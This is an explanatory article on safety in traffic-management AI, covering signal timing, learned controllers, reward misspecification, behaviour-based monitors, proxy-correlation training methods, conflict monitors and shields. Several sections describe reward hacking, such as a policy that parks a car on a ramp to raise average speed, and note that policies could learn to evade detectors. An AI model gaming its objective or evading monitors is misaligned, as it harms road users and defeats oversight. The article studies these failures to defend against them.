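# Safety by design in traffic-management AI, and the line between narrow and broad AI systems

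## How a traffic-management AI works and why its safety is disputed

Traffic-management AI is software that sets signal timings, gives route advice or steers vehicles to improve traffic across a road network. Its safety is disputed, even though it looks like the easiest kind of AI to make safe. It has one job in one city, and most people have seen traffic lights cause nothing worse than delays. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, argue that a modest goal does not make a system safe once it becomes capable enough. Whether that argument applies to a traffic controller depends on the controller's components.

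### What happens at a signalised junction

Traffic lights let streams of traffic that would otherwise collide take turns using the same patch of road. Engineers group these streams into signal phases, which are sets of movements that have green at the same time, such as both directions of the main road going straight on. *Signalized Intersections* (2004), a US design guide from the Federal Highway Administration, includes in each phase the yellow and short red that follow the green, and says a junction typically has two to eight phases. One run through all the phases is a cycle, and the green split is how the green time is divided among them. In a 90-second cycle with two phases and 5 seconds for each changeover, 80 seconds of green remain, and an engineer might give 55 to the main road and 25 to the cross street. Much of what any signal controller does, whether simple or sophisticated, is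 adjust these timings.

Most of a traffic signal's safety depends on the changeover between phases. Yellow warns drivers that their green is ending. A red clearance interval, often called all-red, then delays the next phase while the last cars leave the junction. The National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* calls the two together the change interval. The Federal Highway Administration's earlier *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives a standard formula for both lengths, which doesn't depend on how busy the road is. On level ground, yellow has to last $t + v/2a$, where $t$ is the driver's reaction time (about 1 second), $v$ the approach speed and $a$ the braking rate. The red has to last $(W + L)/v$, the time a car of length $L$ needs to cross a junction of width $W$. At 30 mph, a 70-foot-wide junction at the bottom of a 4% slope needs about 3.6 seconds of yellow and 2 of red.

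Two more settings limit how long the light stays green. A minimum green, 7 to 15 seconds on a typical main road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less, gives drivers time to react before the light changes. A maximum green, 40 to 60 seconds on the same road, ends the phase if someone is waiting elsewhere, which limits the delay to every other movement. It also prevents a broken vehicle detector from holding the green indefinitely, because detectors normally fail by reporting a car that is not there.

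### Fixed-time, actuated, adaptive and learned control

Fixed-time control runs plans that engineers work out in advance from past traffic counts, usually with a different plan for each part of the day. It needs no detectors, but it cannot react to current traffic. Under actuated control, a phase turns green when a detector registers a vehicle and ends when a gap opens in the flow or the green reaches its maximum length. Adaptive control uses a model of traffic flow to continuously adjust the cycle, the splits and the offsets (the lag between greens at successive junctions) across a network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) names SCATS and SCOOT as widely deployed systems of this kind.

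Learned control does not use the traffic model. A program tries out timings over thousands of simulated runs and keeps what works. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that in simulation, at medium levels of traffic, the average delay per vehicle was 50.69 seconds under fixed-time control, 41.52 under actuated control and 27.22 under a learned controller. Kwesiga and colleagues compared their learned controller with a carefully tuned actuated one, the fairer test because actuated control is the prevailing practice, and still found 11–32% less delay across the different traffic movements. Their junction was hypothetical, though, with no right turns and with the simulator's default drivers. A controller they trained on a single pattern of trips got worse when the pattern changed a lot, but training on varied patterns largely fixed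 this.

### The working parts

An actuated, adaptive or learned controller has five working parts: sensors that observe the traffic; an objective that defines what counts as better; a policy, the rule that turns observations into actions; an action interface, the set of all commands the system can issue; and the road users, who respond to the lights in ways nobody programmed.

In the design by Kwesiga and colleagues, the policy receives only the number of vehicles in each lane and the time that each current green has lasted, which makes eighteen numbers for their junction. It can issue only eight commands, each a pair of signal phases. US controllers arrange eight numbered phases in two rings of four and run one phase from each ring at a time. That would allow sixteen pairs, but a "barrier" prevents main-street and cross-street phases from running together, which leaves eight. A neural network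 assigns a probability to each of the eight, and separate code blocks any that would break the minimum green, the clearance times or the barrier rule at that moment.

Nobody writes the policy by hand. Reinforcement learning means training a policy by trial and error to score highly on a numerical reward. The network starts out choosing more or less at random, the simulator plays out the consequences, and the training algorithm makes a choice somewhat more likely if it led to a better score than expected. The reward here is

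$$r_t = -\sum_v \frac{d_{v,t}}{300}$$

where $d_{v,t}$ is the delay, in seconds, of vehicle $v$ at time $t$, and the sum runs over every vehicle approaching the junction. More delay means a lower score. Since a stopped car's delay keeps growing and the sum recurs at each decision, one car that waits two minutes costs more than two cars that wait one minute each. The best score the formula allows is zero.

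The formula leaves out pedestrians, noise and ambulances. The designers presumably care about all of these, so the formula is only a stand-in for what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls what the designers want the true reward and the measurable stand-in the proxy reward, and assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that does badly on the true reward.

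A side effect is a change that the task does not require and the objective does not account for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the standard example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which will probably knock over a vase on the way because its reward does not depend on the vase. A traffic-management AI might similarly shift a queue of idling cars onto a quiet street.

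Each part can also fail when the system leaves the simulator. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and moved them to a second that represented the real world, changing one thing at a time: noisy or failed sensors, a lag before a command takes effect, different driving behaviour, or a hidden objective that also counted things like emissions and safety. They used ten road networks of 1 to 16 signals. Performance fell under all four kinds of change, and it fell most with the lag. Except for problems with carrying out commands, a remedy that helped on one network could fail on another. This practical difficulty partly explains why so much of the evidence for learned control still comes from simulators.

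### What cities are running

Google Research's *Green Light*, the most widespread traffic-management AI project of recent years, advises cities on signal timing but does not control the lights. Google infers a junction's existing timings from Google Maps driving data, looks for an improvement and sends the city a recommendation, such as a few more seconds of green at one point in the cycle. The city's engineers accept or reject it. In Vancouver, where a pilot began on July 17, 2026, Google has no link to the signal system and does not receive the city's timing plans, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

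Sources differ on how many cities take part in Project Green Light. Google (2025) counted 18 in May 2025, and Daily Hive reported about 20 in summer 2026. Google Research now describes the service as "available in over 100 cities", which may be a looser way of counting. The headline benefit is a potential reduction of up to 30% in stops and 10% in emissions. A footnote to *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* attributes the figure for stops to Google's own before-and-after analysis of tests in 2022 and 2023. The emissions figure comes from a model. An "up to" figure measured by the supplier is weak evidence of what a typical junction gains. However, human timing decisions are not a high standard to beat. Google Research also lists a study of more than 9,900 junctions in ten cities, in which many of the changes to cycle length made delay worse.

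Beijing has gone further and lets software operate the lights. In Haidian district, a large AI model analyses flows and queues, and the system can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that the system runs at 19 junctions and that, at 13 of them, speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. In Chaoyang district, 62 junctions use a system of five cooperating software agents, including one that diagnoses problems, one that generates new timings and one that sends them to the lights. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that average delay at the main junctions there fell by more than 15% and stops along the main road fell by 25.2%. It attributes these figures to "monitoring" without naming who did it. Shanghai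 uses AI at more than 1,200 junctions, according to People's Daily Online's *上海でAIが1200か所以上の交差点の渋滞緩和に貢献* (2026).

None of these figures comes from an independent controlled trial. It is easy to believe that the lights improved, particularly where they had run on fixed timings, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### A district of 20 junctions

Suppose a city installs a controller to reduce average delay across a district of 20 junctions. It counts vehicles with cameras and detectors, and chooses which pair of phases comes next at each junction. With eight pairs per junction, the district has $8^{20}$ possible settings at any one moment, roughly a billion billion, all of them patterns of coloured lights.

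In an ordinary failure, a traffic controller might reduce average delay by making a few drivers wait much longer. Suppose a main road carries 1,800 cars an hour and a side street carries 40. By holding each side-street car for an extra 200 seconds, the controller saves each main-road driver 5 seconds. The main road gains 9,000 seconds an hour and the side street loses 8,000, so average delay falls and the controller has met its objective. Angry side-street drivers complain to the city, and an engineer caps the wait. The harm is real, but it is local and visible, and anyone with access to the settings can undo it.

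Alignment theorists have a different fear, that a powerful AI could satisfy an everyday goal in a harmful way. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a spam filter. A weak one sorts messages more or less as intended, but a very powerful one could also satisfy its goal by shutting down the internet, just as killing a patient would satisfy the goal of ridding her body of cancer. Similarly, a traffic-management system could remove traffic by removing the drivers. The delay formula above does not rule this out, because it gives an empty junction the maximum score of zero whether the drivers are dead or asleep at home.

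A policy that receives eighteen numbers and picks one of eight commands will not do that. It knows only how many drivers are in each lane, and it can influence them only through the lights. Marklund and colleagues argue more generally that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that, under the conditions they study, simple or even random behaviour is safe. For example, an AI that maintains an energy grid's software might cause minor problems if it acted at random, but it would need considerable skill to get a harmful change accepted. On their account, catastrophe comes from pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes with extraordinary competence. They also prove, within their model, that limiting capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and leaves the system useful.

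The theory behind the frightening case therefore also implies that today's signal controllers are far from it. But the objective "reduce average delay" stays the same when a city replaces the small network with something far more capable, and Haidian already has a large model analysing its junctions. Any safety that came from the old policy's weakness would be lost in the replacement, while safety that came from the action interface might remain.

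### Two questions

One question is whether engineers can build a traffic-management AI that cannot cause extreme side effects, which is a stricter requirement than making them unlikely. The other is what makes a system narrow or broad, since the natural reply to worries about side effects is that traffic-management AI is only narrow.

People use "narrow" to describe at least four aspects of an AI system. The first is its skills. LessWrong's *Narrow AI* defines the term by a limited domain, such as chess or driving, and allows for degrees of generality. The second is its goal, meaning how much space, time and quantity the objective covers. The third is its permitted actions, which for a signal controller are a short list of phases. The fourth is its influence, meaning how far its effects spread.

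A system can be narrow in one of these ways and not in another. Keeping a street corner at constant brightness is a narrow goal, but the sun interferes with it every morning, and how far a system would go to prevent that depends on its skills and on what actions it can take. Keep The Future Human, a website that argues against building fully general AI, places systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable" among the least problematic, with the Go program AlphaGo as its example. That category requires both narrowness and control, and even then the site does not call such tools inherently safe, comparing them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

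## What happens when the traffic objective leaves something out

The controller for the district of 20 junctions has a single objective, reducing average delay, which leaves out pedestrians, noise and ambulances. Any objective short enough to write down leaves something out. How much this matters depends on how a policy handles whatever its objective omits, which researchers have tested in simulated traffic.

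In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed objectives for four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Four of the nine concern traffic. In these tests, the learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars rather than controlling traffic lights. Its only inputs are the positions and speeds of those cars and their immediate neighbours. The simulator, Flow, fills the rest of the road with cars that imitate human drivers, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car ahead.

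Pan and colleagues used two road layouts. In the merge network, cars from an on-ramp join a highway. In the bottleneck network, one to four automated cars and 10 to 20 human-driven ones drive through a stretch where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

The true reward in these tests is higher for short commutes and little acceleration, since hard acceleration burns fuel. Each of the four proxies differs from the true reward in one of three ways.

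A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. One of the traffic proxies penalised acceleration too little, and another penalised lane changes too little. A proxy has the wrong concept (Pan and colleagues call this "ontological") if it uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea. The third proxy used average speed instead of commute time. A proxy has the wrong scope if it covers only part of the space or time that matters. The fourth proxy measured speed only near the merge. Pan and colleagues also describe a city that monitors speeds on its highways but not on its local streets, because covering every road costs too much. A system may then raise highway speeds by pushing congestion onto the local streets, as a navigation app can.

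All three errors could easily occur in the district of 20 junctions. Engineers might give a minute of a pedestrian's delay a tenth of the weight of a driver's, or use average speed instead of delay because speed is easier to measure. They might also count only the cars inside the district. The controller could then lower average delay by holding cars at the district's edge, where their waiting time would not be counted.

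Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward. Penalising acceleration too little did no harm. With each of the other three traffic proxies, larger policies did worse on the true reward, and the drop came when behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size, which the researchers call a phase transition. Five of the study's nine proxies led to a drop, and four of those drops were sudden. The results show that some flaws are harmless and that it is hard to tell which ones by reading the formula. The counts don't measure how often real objectives fail, because the researchers chose proxies they knew to be flawed.

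### The car that never merges

The clearest failure occurred on the merge network when the objective was average speed instead of commute time. Small policies let the automated car merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger policies kept the car stopped on the ramp, so the highway cars no longer had to make room. Because highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, average speed rose even though the ramp traffic was stuck.

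Suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and all of them average 27 metres per second if the ramp car merges. If it stops instead and the others do 30, the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 30 + 1 \times 0}{21} \approx 28.6$$

The proxy has gone up by 1.6 metres per second, but one driver never arrives. Parking that driver's car raises the average if each of the other cars gains more than 27/20 = 1.35 metres per second. With a hundred cars on the highway, a gain of 0.27 metres per second would be enough.

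Measuring commute time reverses the result, though not immediately. If the trip is 2,700 metres long, it takes 100 seconds at the lower speed and 90 at the higher one, so the twenty highway drivers save a total of 200 seconds. The parked driver's delay cancels that saving once his trip has lasted 300 seconds. After an hour, the average commute is 257 seconds instead of 100. But a test that ended after four minutes would have put the average at 97 seconds and favoured parking, so even the right measure can mislead if the test is too short.

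The larger policy did better than the small one at what the proxy rewarded, so it was not malfunctioning. This failure can also occur without advanced AI. The well-behaved policy that Pan and colleagues used for comparison on this task had a single hidden layer of four units, which is tiny even for a neural network of the time. Factors other than size also mattered. When the researchers kept the network the same but let it choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy score hardly changed and the true reward fell.

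Sudden changes in behavior are awkward for a city because engineers might test a small policy, find that it behaves well, and later install a larger one with the same objective. They would have little warning from the trend in the earlier results that the larger policy could behave differently.

### Whether monitoring would catch it

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could flag the bad policies without access to the true reward, which may be available only occasionally in real traffic. They gave the monitor a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, though not optimal. One of the researchers labelled other policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, and left out the ambiguous ones. The monitor then had to tell the two groups apart by how much each policy's behaviour differed from that of the trusted one.

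Every ten steps of a simulated run, one of their detectors takes the situation that the unknown policy has reached and compares the accelerations that each policy might choose there. It measures the difference as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and averages this over the run. A second detector uses the Hellinger distance and takes its range over the run instead of its mean. Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%.

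| Traffic task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The samples are small. The best result, 88.9%, amounts to ordering 24 of 27 pairs of policies correctly. The first detector did little better than chance on the wrong-concept task with the parked car, even though a person watching the road would have seen the problem at once. The second detector did better on that task but worse on the other three. A possible explanation is that the policies differ sharply at a few moments and hardly at all otherwise, so averaging hides the difference. To pick the right detector, an engineer would have to know what kind of failure to expect.

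Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy to avoid setting off the detector would also push the policy towards behaviour that the detector misses. The detector would have to remain reliable under that pressure.

A log of individual travel times would have revealed the parked car more reliably than any of these statistics. In the district, an alarm on the longest wait at each junction would likewise flag a forgotten side street. Such monitoring works well for harms that someone has thought to measure, but harms are harder to detect when the relevant quantity is missing from both the objective and the log.

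### Why an uncounted quantity goes to an extreme

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a policy will change things its objective does not mention rather than leave them alone.

In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so a constraint limits how much of them there can be in total. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows. If this process converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its minimum.

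The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled while an attribute the proxy omits is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute a little frees some of the resource, which the system can use to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the system had not settled.

Suppose a junction has 80 seconds of green time per cycle to share between cars and a separate pedestrian phase, and the value to the city is $\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{p}$, where $c$ and $p$ are the seconds that each group gets. The square roots mean that extra seconds are worth less to a group that already has plenty. If the junction starts with 20 seconds for cars and 60 for pedestrians, the value is 12.2. A controller that counts only cars shifts time to them, and the value rises to a peak of 12.6 when each group has 40 seconds. The controller keeps shifting time until cars have all 80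 seconds, and the value falls to 8.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall when they modelled a system that recommends online content, whichever two of its four attributes they included in the proxy objective.

Their main theorem is stronger, and gives conditions under which fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's wellbeing below any given level. One condition is, roughly, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or has a bad result. This holds, for instance, when gains in each attribute become steadily less valuable relative to the resources they require. The other condition is that at least one attribute the proxy leaves out has a low enough minimum value.

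For a traffic controller, the condition about the floor is the most important to check, because the floor limits how far an uncounted quantity can fall. The theorem gives only the direction in which it moves. If separate code guarantees pedestrians 15 seconds in the example above, the controller stops at 65 and 15, and the value is 11.9, only slightly below where it started. Every signal controller has floors of this kind in its minimum greens and clearance times. A shield, a separate component that replaces any action that would break a stated safety rule, can also set one. Outside the model, harm from an omission also requires that the system be able to trade the omitted attribute away. Signals can take time from pedestrians but can't take money from the city's hospitals, so leaving hospital budgets out of the objective does no harm.

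The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* was favourable overall but recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The assumption of complete optimisation is a good reason for that concern, because real controllers usually stop well short of the best possible score. In the example, the early increases in the score also raised the total value to the city, even though pedestrians lost time.

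Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe changes to the set-up under which the result no longer holds. If the system keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. Another change is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revision alone does not guarantee an improvement, because a system could in principle wreck an uncounted attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. But each interval does bring an improvement if the system never wastes resources, the proxy always covers what people currently care about most, and the world changes slowly compared with the time between revisions. This continues until the attributes people care about most all matter equally at the margin.

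This second remedy is similar to an engineer capping the wait on a side street after drivers complain. It works only if people can still change the objective, which is easy to protect when the system's only commands are pairs of signal phases. Someone also has to notice the omission, and the people left out of an objective may not be the ones who complain most.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

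Revising the objective takes time, and some harm happens before the revision is done. Another approach is to keep the flawed proxy but limit how far the policy may stray from behaviour that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops this approach from a definition of a reasonable proxy.

Designers tend to choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in the situations they have in mind. When people drive normally, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues call an objective a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a trusted "base" policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, the two rewards can still disagree completely in situations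 that the base policy never reaches. The parked car is an example, since human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

The sign of the correlation depends on whose behaviour is measured. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for this proxy under their own learned policies, both early in training and at the end. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive one under human-like driving, so a designer who checks the proxy against ordinary traffic data would see nothing wrong with it.

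From this definition, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true improvement. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ its gain on the proxy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The square-root term penalizes the new policy for differing from the base policy, and it shrinks as the correlation improves. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) compares how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action. It grows very quickly when the new policy often reaches combinations that the base policy rarely reached.

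An example with two cases, standing on the ramp and moving, shows how quickly the penalty grows as the new policy departs from the base policy. Suppose the base policy spends a thousandth of its time standing and the new policy spends half. Then $\chi^2$ is about 249, and with a correlation of 0.5 the penalty is 13.7 standard deviations. The proxy would have to improve by more than that before the bound guaranteed any real improvement. If the new policy only doubles the standing time, to two thousandths, the penalty is about 0.03 standard deviations.

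Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty of this form from the proxy during training, a method they call ORPO. They tested it on the merge network, with average speed as the proxy and a base policy that imitates a standard model of human driving. The true reward is the negative of a measure of commute time, so higher is better. The figures are medians over five training runs.

| Policy | True reward |
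|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 |
| Base policy (imitates human drivers) | −2,280 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to the base policy | −1,150 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

Training on the proxy alone gave results about 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the penalty, training on the same flawed proxy achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. This recovery depends on the strength of the penalty. At a quarter of the best strength, the score fell back to −54,350. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the strength that did best on the true reward, but a city that could measure the true reward would not need the proxy.

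*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), a follow-up, addresses this weakness. Its method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy, rather than relying on one proxy being roughly right. An explicit formula gives this worst reward, so the method becomes another penalised objective and remains practical to train.

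On the same traffic task, their robust policy scored −750 on the true reward, against −666 for ORPO and −1,004 for the trusted policy. (These scores use a different scale from the table above, so they can't be compared across the two studies.) The robust policy therefore did somewhat worse than ORPO on the reward that happened to be the true one, but it did much better in the worst case. For a correlation of 0.3, its worst-case score was about −268, against −51,300 for ORPO. Part of the reason is that ORPO poorly estimated how far its policy differed from the trusted policy, so its policy still visited situations that the trusted policy never reached.

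Liu and colleagues measure the worst case on a scale where the trusted policy scores zero, so a worst case of −268, though far better than −51,300, does not guarantee doing as well as the trusted policy. The method is also sensitive to the correlation the engineer assumes. Of the nine values Liu and colleagues tried on the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a better true reward than the trusted policy. They picked 0.3 by its worst-case score, without using the true reward. That worked here, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the value when the correlation is unknown.

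A second version of their method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. It did almost as well as ORPO on the true reward, at −675, and engineers can use it to see which weights would hurt the policy most. But its advantage shrank when the researchers tested it with features that had been missing during training. That is a serious limitation here, since the method is supposed to handle forgotten features.

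### What the trusted policy has to be like

Both methods replace part of the difficulty of specifying the objective with the difficulty of choosing a trusted policy. In the district of 20 junctions, the obvious candidate is the current signal timings, which have run for years without disaster, but they have to meet several conditions.

The trusted policy has to be acceptable in the respects that the objective leaves out. The bound can guarantee an improvement on the trusted policy, but it does not show that the trusted policy was good enough to begin with. If the present timings give elderly pedestrians too little time to cross, a policy that stays close to those timings will probably do the same.

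The trusted policy also has to be varied enough. The bound applies only if the new policy takes no action that the trusted policy would never take in the same situation. A fixed-time plan shows the same lights at the same point in the cycle however long the queues are, so the condition, taken literally, would forbid every change that a learned controller might make. Data from actuated signals would help, because these signals respond to traffic and so behave in more varied ways. Laidlaw and colleagues faced a similar problem in a toy task about watering tomatoes, and made the base policy act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement. Random signal changes are less attractive on real streets, although a city could try small variations in green time within safe limits.

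Finally, under the trusted policy, the proxy has to correlate with everything the city cares about, including what nobody wrote down. This is plausible for drivers' delay, but for night-time noise or ambulance delays the correlation could be close to zero or negative, and there may be no data to check. These methods are useful against a known kind of mistake, where an optimiser finds strange behaviour that never occurs in ordinary traffic, but they are weaker against harms that are already present in ordinary traffic and that a policy can gradually make worse.

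### How large the harm gets

The parked car shows that a system with narrow skills, inputs and actions can still do its intended job badly. On a real road, a car stopped at the end of a ramp could cause a fatal crash. But the harm would be limited to other road users, and someone could fix the objective by changing it from speed back to commute time.

Marklund and colleagues use a more demanding standard for catastrophe. A policy that contains no information about the world or about what people want, such as an untrained neural network, achieves little, and a robot running on one would fall over. A highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal could do far worse by rearranging the world into something unrecognisable. They define catastrophe as a result below some threshold between these two. They also argue that, in a complex environment, designers would have to supply an impractically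 large amount of information to make a fixed objective about outcomes safe for a capable system, so adding pedestrians and then ambulances to the formula would not be enough.

The traffic experiments are far from those conditions. A few small neural networks set the accelerations of a few cars. The worst failure was a blocked ramp, and none of the failures had effects beyond the road network.

The simulator contains only roads and cars, so the experiments could not have shown a policy interfering with a power supply or persuading an official. They are good evidence that flawed objectives cause trouble in narrow systems and that more capable policies can make it worse, but weak evidence that the trouble would stay limited to traffic if a more capable system ran the lights. A better reason to expect that, which also applied to hospital budgets, is that the controller can exploit an omission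 only if its commands can affect what was left out.

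## Limits on what the system is able to do

A city can make a traffic controller safer by restricting the commands it can issue, without changing its objective. If the controller for the 20 junctions can only request pairs of compatible signal phases, a flaw in its delay formula can't make it give green to two streams that would collide. Traffic engineers restricted controllers this way long before they used machine learning. Separate hardware at each junction also checks the lights, so enforcing the restriction doesn't depend on the controller.

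### The conflict monitor

In the United States, this hardware is the conflict monitor, which sits between the controller and the lamps. Some documents call it a malfunction management unit, and a test method from Washington State's transport department treats the two names as synonyms (WSDOT, 2024). *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a whitelist of light states.

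The whitelist is hardwired rather than stored in software. A jumper on the monitor's circuit board connects each pair of phases that may run together. If two phases without a jumper between them become active at once, the monitor overrides the controller and puts the junction into a known safe state. It does the same if a yellow or red light is too short.

The monitor detects conflicts from the voltages at the terminals that feed the lamps, not from the controller's commands, so it can also catch a faulty relay that lights a lamp the controller didn't turn on. *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, which covers one model, lists conflicting green, yellow or walk signals as triggers. With red monitoring switched on, that model also reacts when an approach has no light or shows two colours at once.

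According to EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* (2017), the same model never registers a fault when conflicting signals overlap for less than 200 milliseconds, typically registers one at 350, and always does above 450. A car at 30 mph travels 4.7 metres in 350 milliseconds. A string of shorter overlaps could escape this test, so the monitor also adds up repeated pulses. EDI gives a response time of 1 to 10.4 seconds for these, depending on their length and frequency.

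After a fault, the lights flash until someone resets the monitor. The junction that Ghena and colleagues photographed falls back to flashing yellow on the main road and red on the side road, while the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* specifies flashing red on every approach.

This protection is the same whether the controller is a simple timer or a large neural network, because it doesn't depend on how the controller picks its commands. But it covers very little. The monitor permits red on every approach, so it doesn't check that anyone ever gets a green. The protection also depends on the monitor's programming card being right for the junction. WSDOT tests monitors with a laboratory card in place of the supplied one, so a pass shows that the electronics work but doesn't show whether the supplied card suits its junction.

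### Three rules for a shield

The monitor reacts only after a fault has reached the lamps, and then it ends normal operation. A shield acts earlier, on the command itself, and lets the controller keep running. It can also enforce rules that the monitor doesn't check. Suppose the city sets three rules for each junction: no conflicting greens, a yellow of at least 4 seconds, and a green for every approach within 120 seconds.

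Engineers first write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard version in which $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from now on" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". If each step lasts one second, and $g_A$ and $y_A$ mean that phase A has green or yellow, the rule against conflicting greens is

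$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(g_A \wedge g_B)$$

The yellow rule applies whenever a green ends:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((g_A \wedge \mathbf{X}\neg g_A) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}y_A \wedge \mathbf{X}^2y_A \wedge \mathbf{X}^3y_A \wedge \mathbf{X}^4y_A)\big)$$

The waiting rule requires a green at some point in the next 120 seconds, whenever one starts counting:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(g_B \vee \mathbf{X}g_B \vee \dots \vee \mathbf{X}^{120}g_B)$$

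The full set repeats these formulas for every phase and every conflicting pair. All of them are safety formulas in the technical sense, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite time and nothing later can repair it. "Every approach eventually gets a green" is not a safety formula, because however long a driver has waited, the green might still come. Adding a deadline makes it one. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues study rules with such deadlines, known as bounded-liveness properties, using the Simplex architecture, which engineers first introduced to safely upgrade control systems in operation.

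The next step is to model everything the rules depend on, which here is only the signal itself: which lights are on, how long they have been on, and how long ago each phase was last green. None of the rules depends on cars, so the model doesn't have to predict traffic.

A program then treats the model as a game between the controller, which picks the commands, and an environment, which picks whatever is uncertain. The program starts from the states that already break a rule. It adds every state in which no command is sure to avoid them, and repeats this until no more can be added. In each remaining state, at least one command is sure to lead to another remaining state, and the shield is a table of those commands.

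Suppose a junction has three phases, A, B and C, and only one can be green at a time. Changing phases takes 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red, and each green lasts at least 10 seconds. A is green and has passed its minimum, and B last had green 100 seconds ago. If the policy selects C, the shield blocks it, even though a green for C breaks no rule by itself. The change to C would take 6 seconds, its minimum green 10 and the change to B another 6, so B would wait 122 seconds, which is over the 120-second limit. The shield would allow the policy to change to B or to stay with A for up to 14 more seconds. A simpler check that acted only when B reached 120 seconds would be too late, because B could then get its green on time only if the lights skipped the yellow or showed two greens at once.

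During operation, the shield checks each command the policy proposes against the table and replaces any command the table doesn't allow. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, identify two strengths of classical shields like this one. A system that starts in a safe state never breaks the rules, and the shield never interferes with a policy that already obeys them.

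Solving the game also shows whether the rules are compatible. With these timings and $N$ phases that each need a turn, a phase waits at least $16N - 10$ seconds between greens, which is 118 seconds for eight phases and 134 for nine. No controller could therefore follow all three rules at a junction with nine phases, and the engineers would learn this before installing anything.

The model can become too large. With three phases, the two waiting times alone have $121^2 = 14{,}641$ combinations at one junction, and a single model of 20 such junctions would have about $10^{83}$. None of the three rules connects one junction to another, so the city can install 20 small shields instead. A rule against queues that reach back into the next junction would need a larger model.

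The waiting rule guarantees only that the light will turn green, but the queue may not clear. Enforcing a rule that every car must get through within 120 seconds would require a model of arriving traffic, and no controller could satisfy that rule in heavy enough traffic.

### Shields that respond to queues

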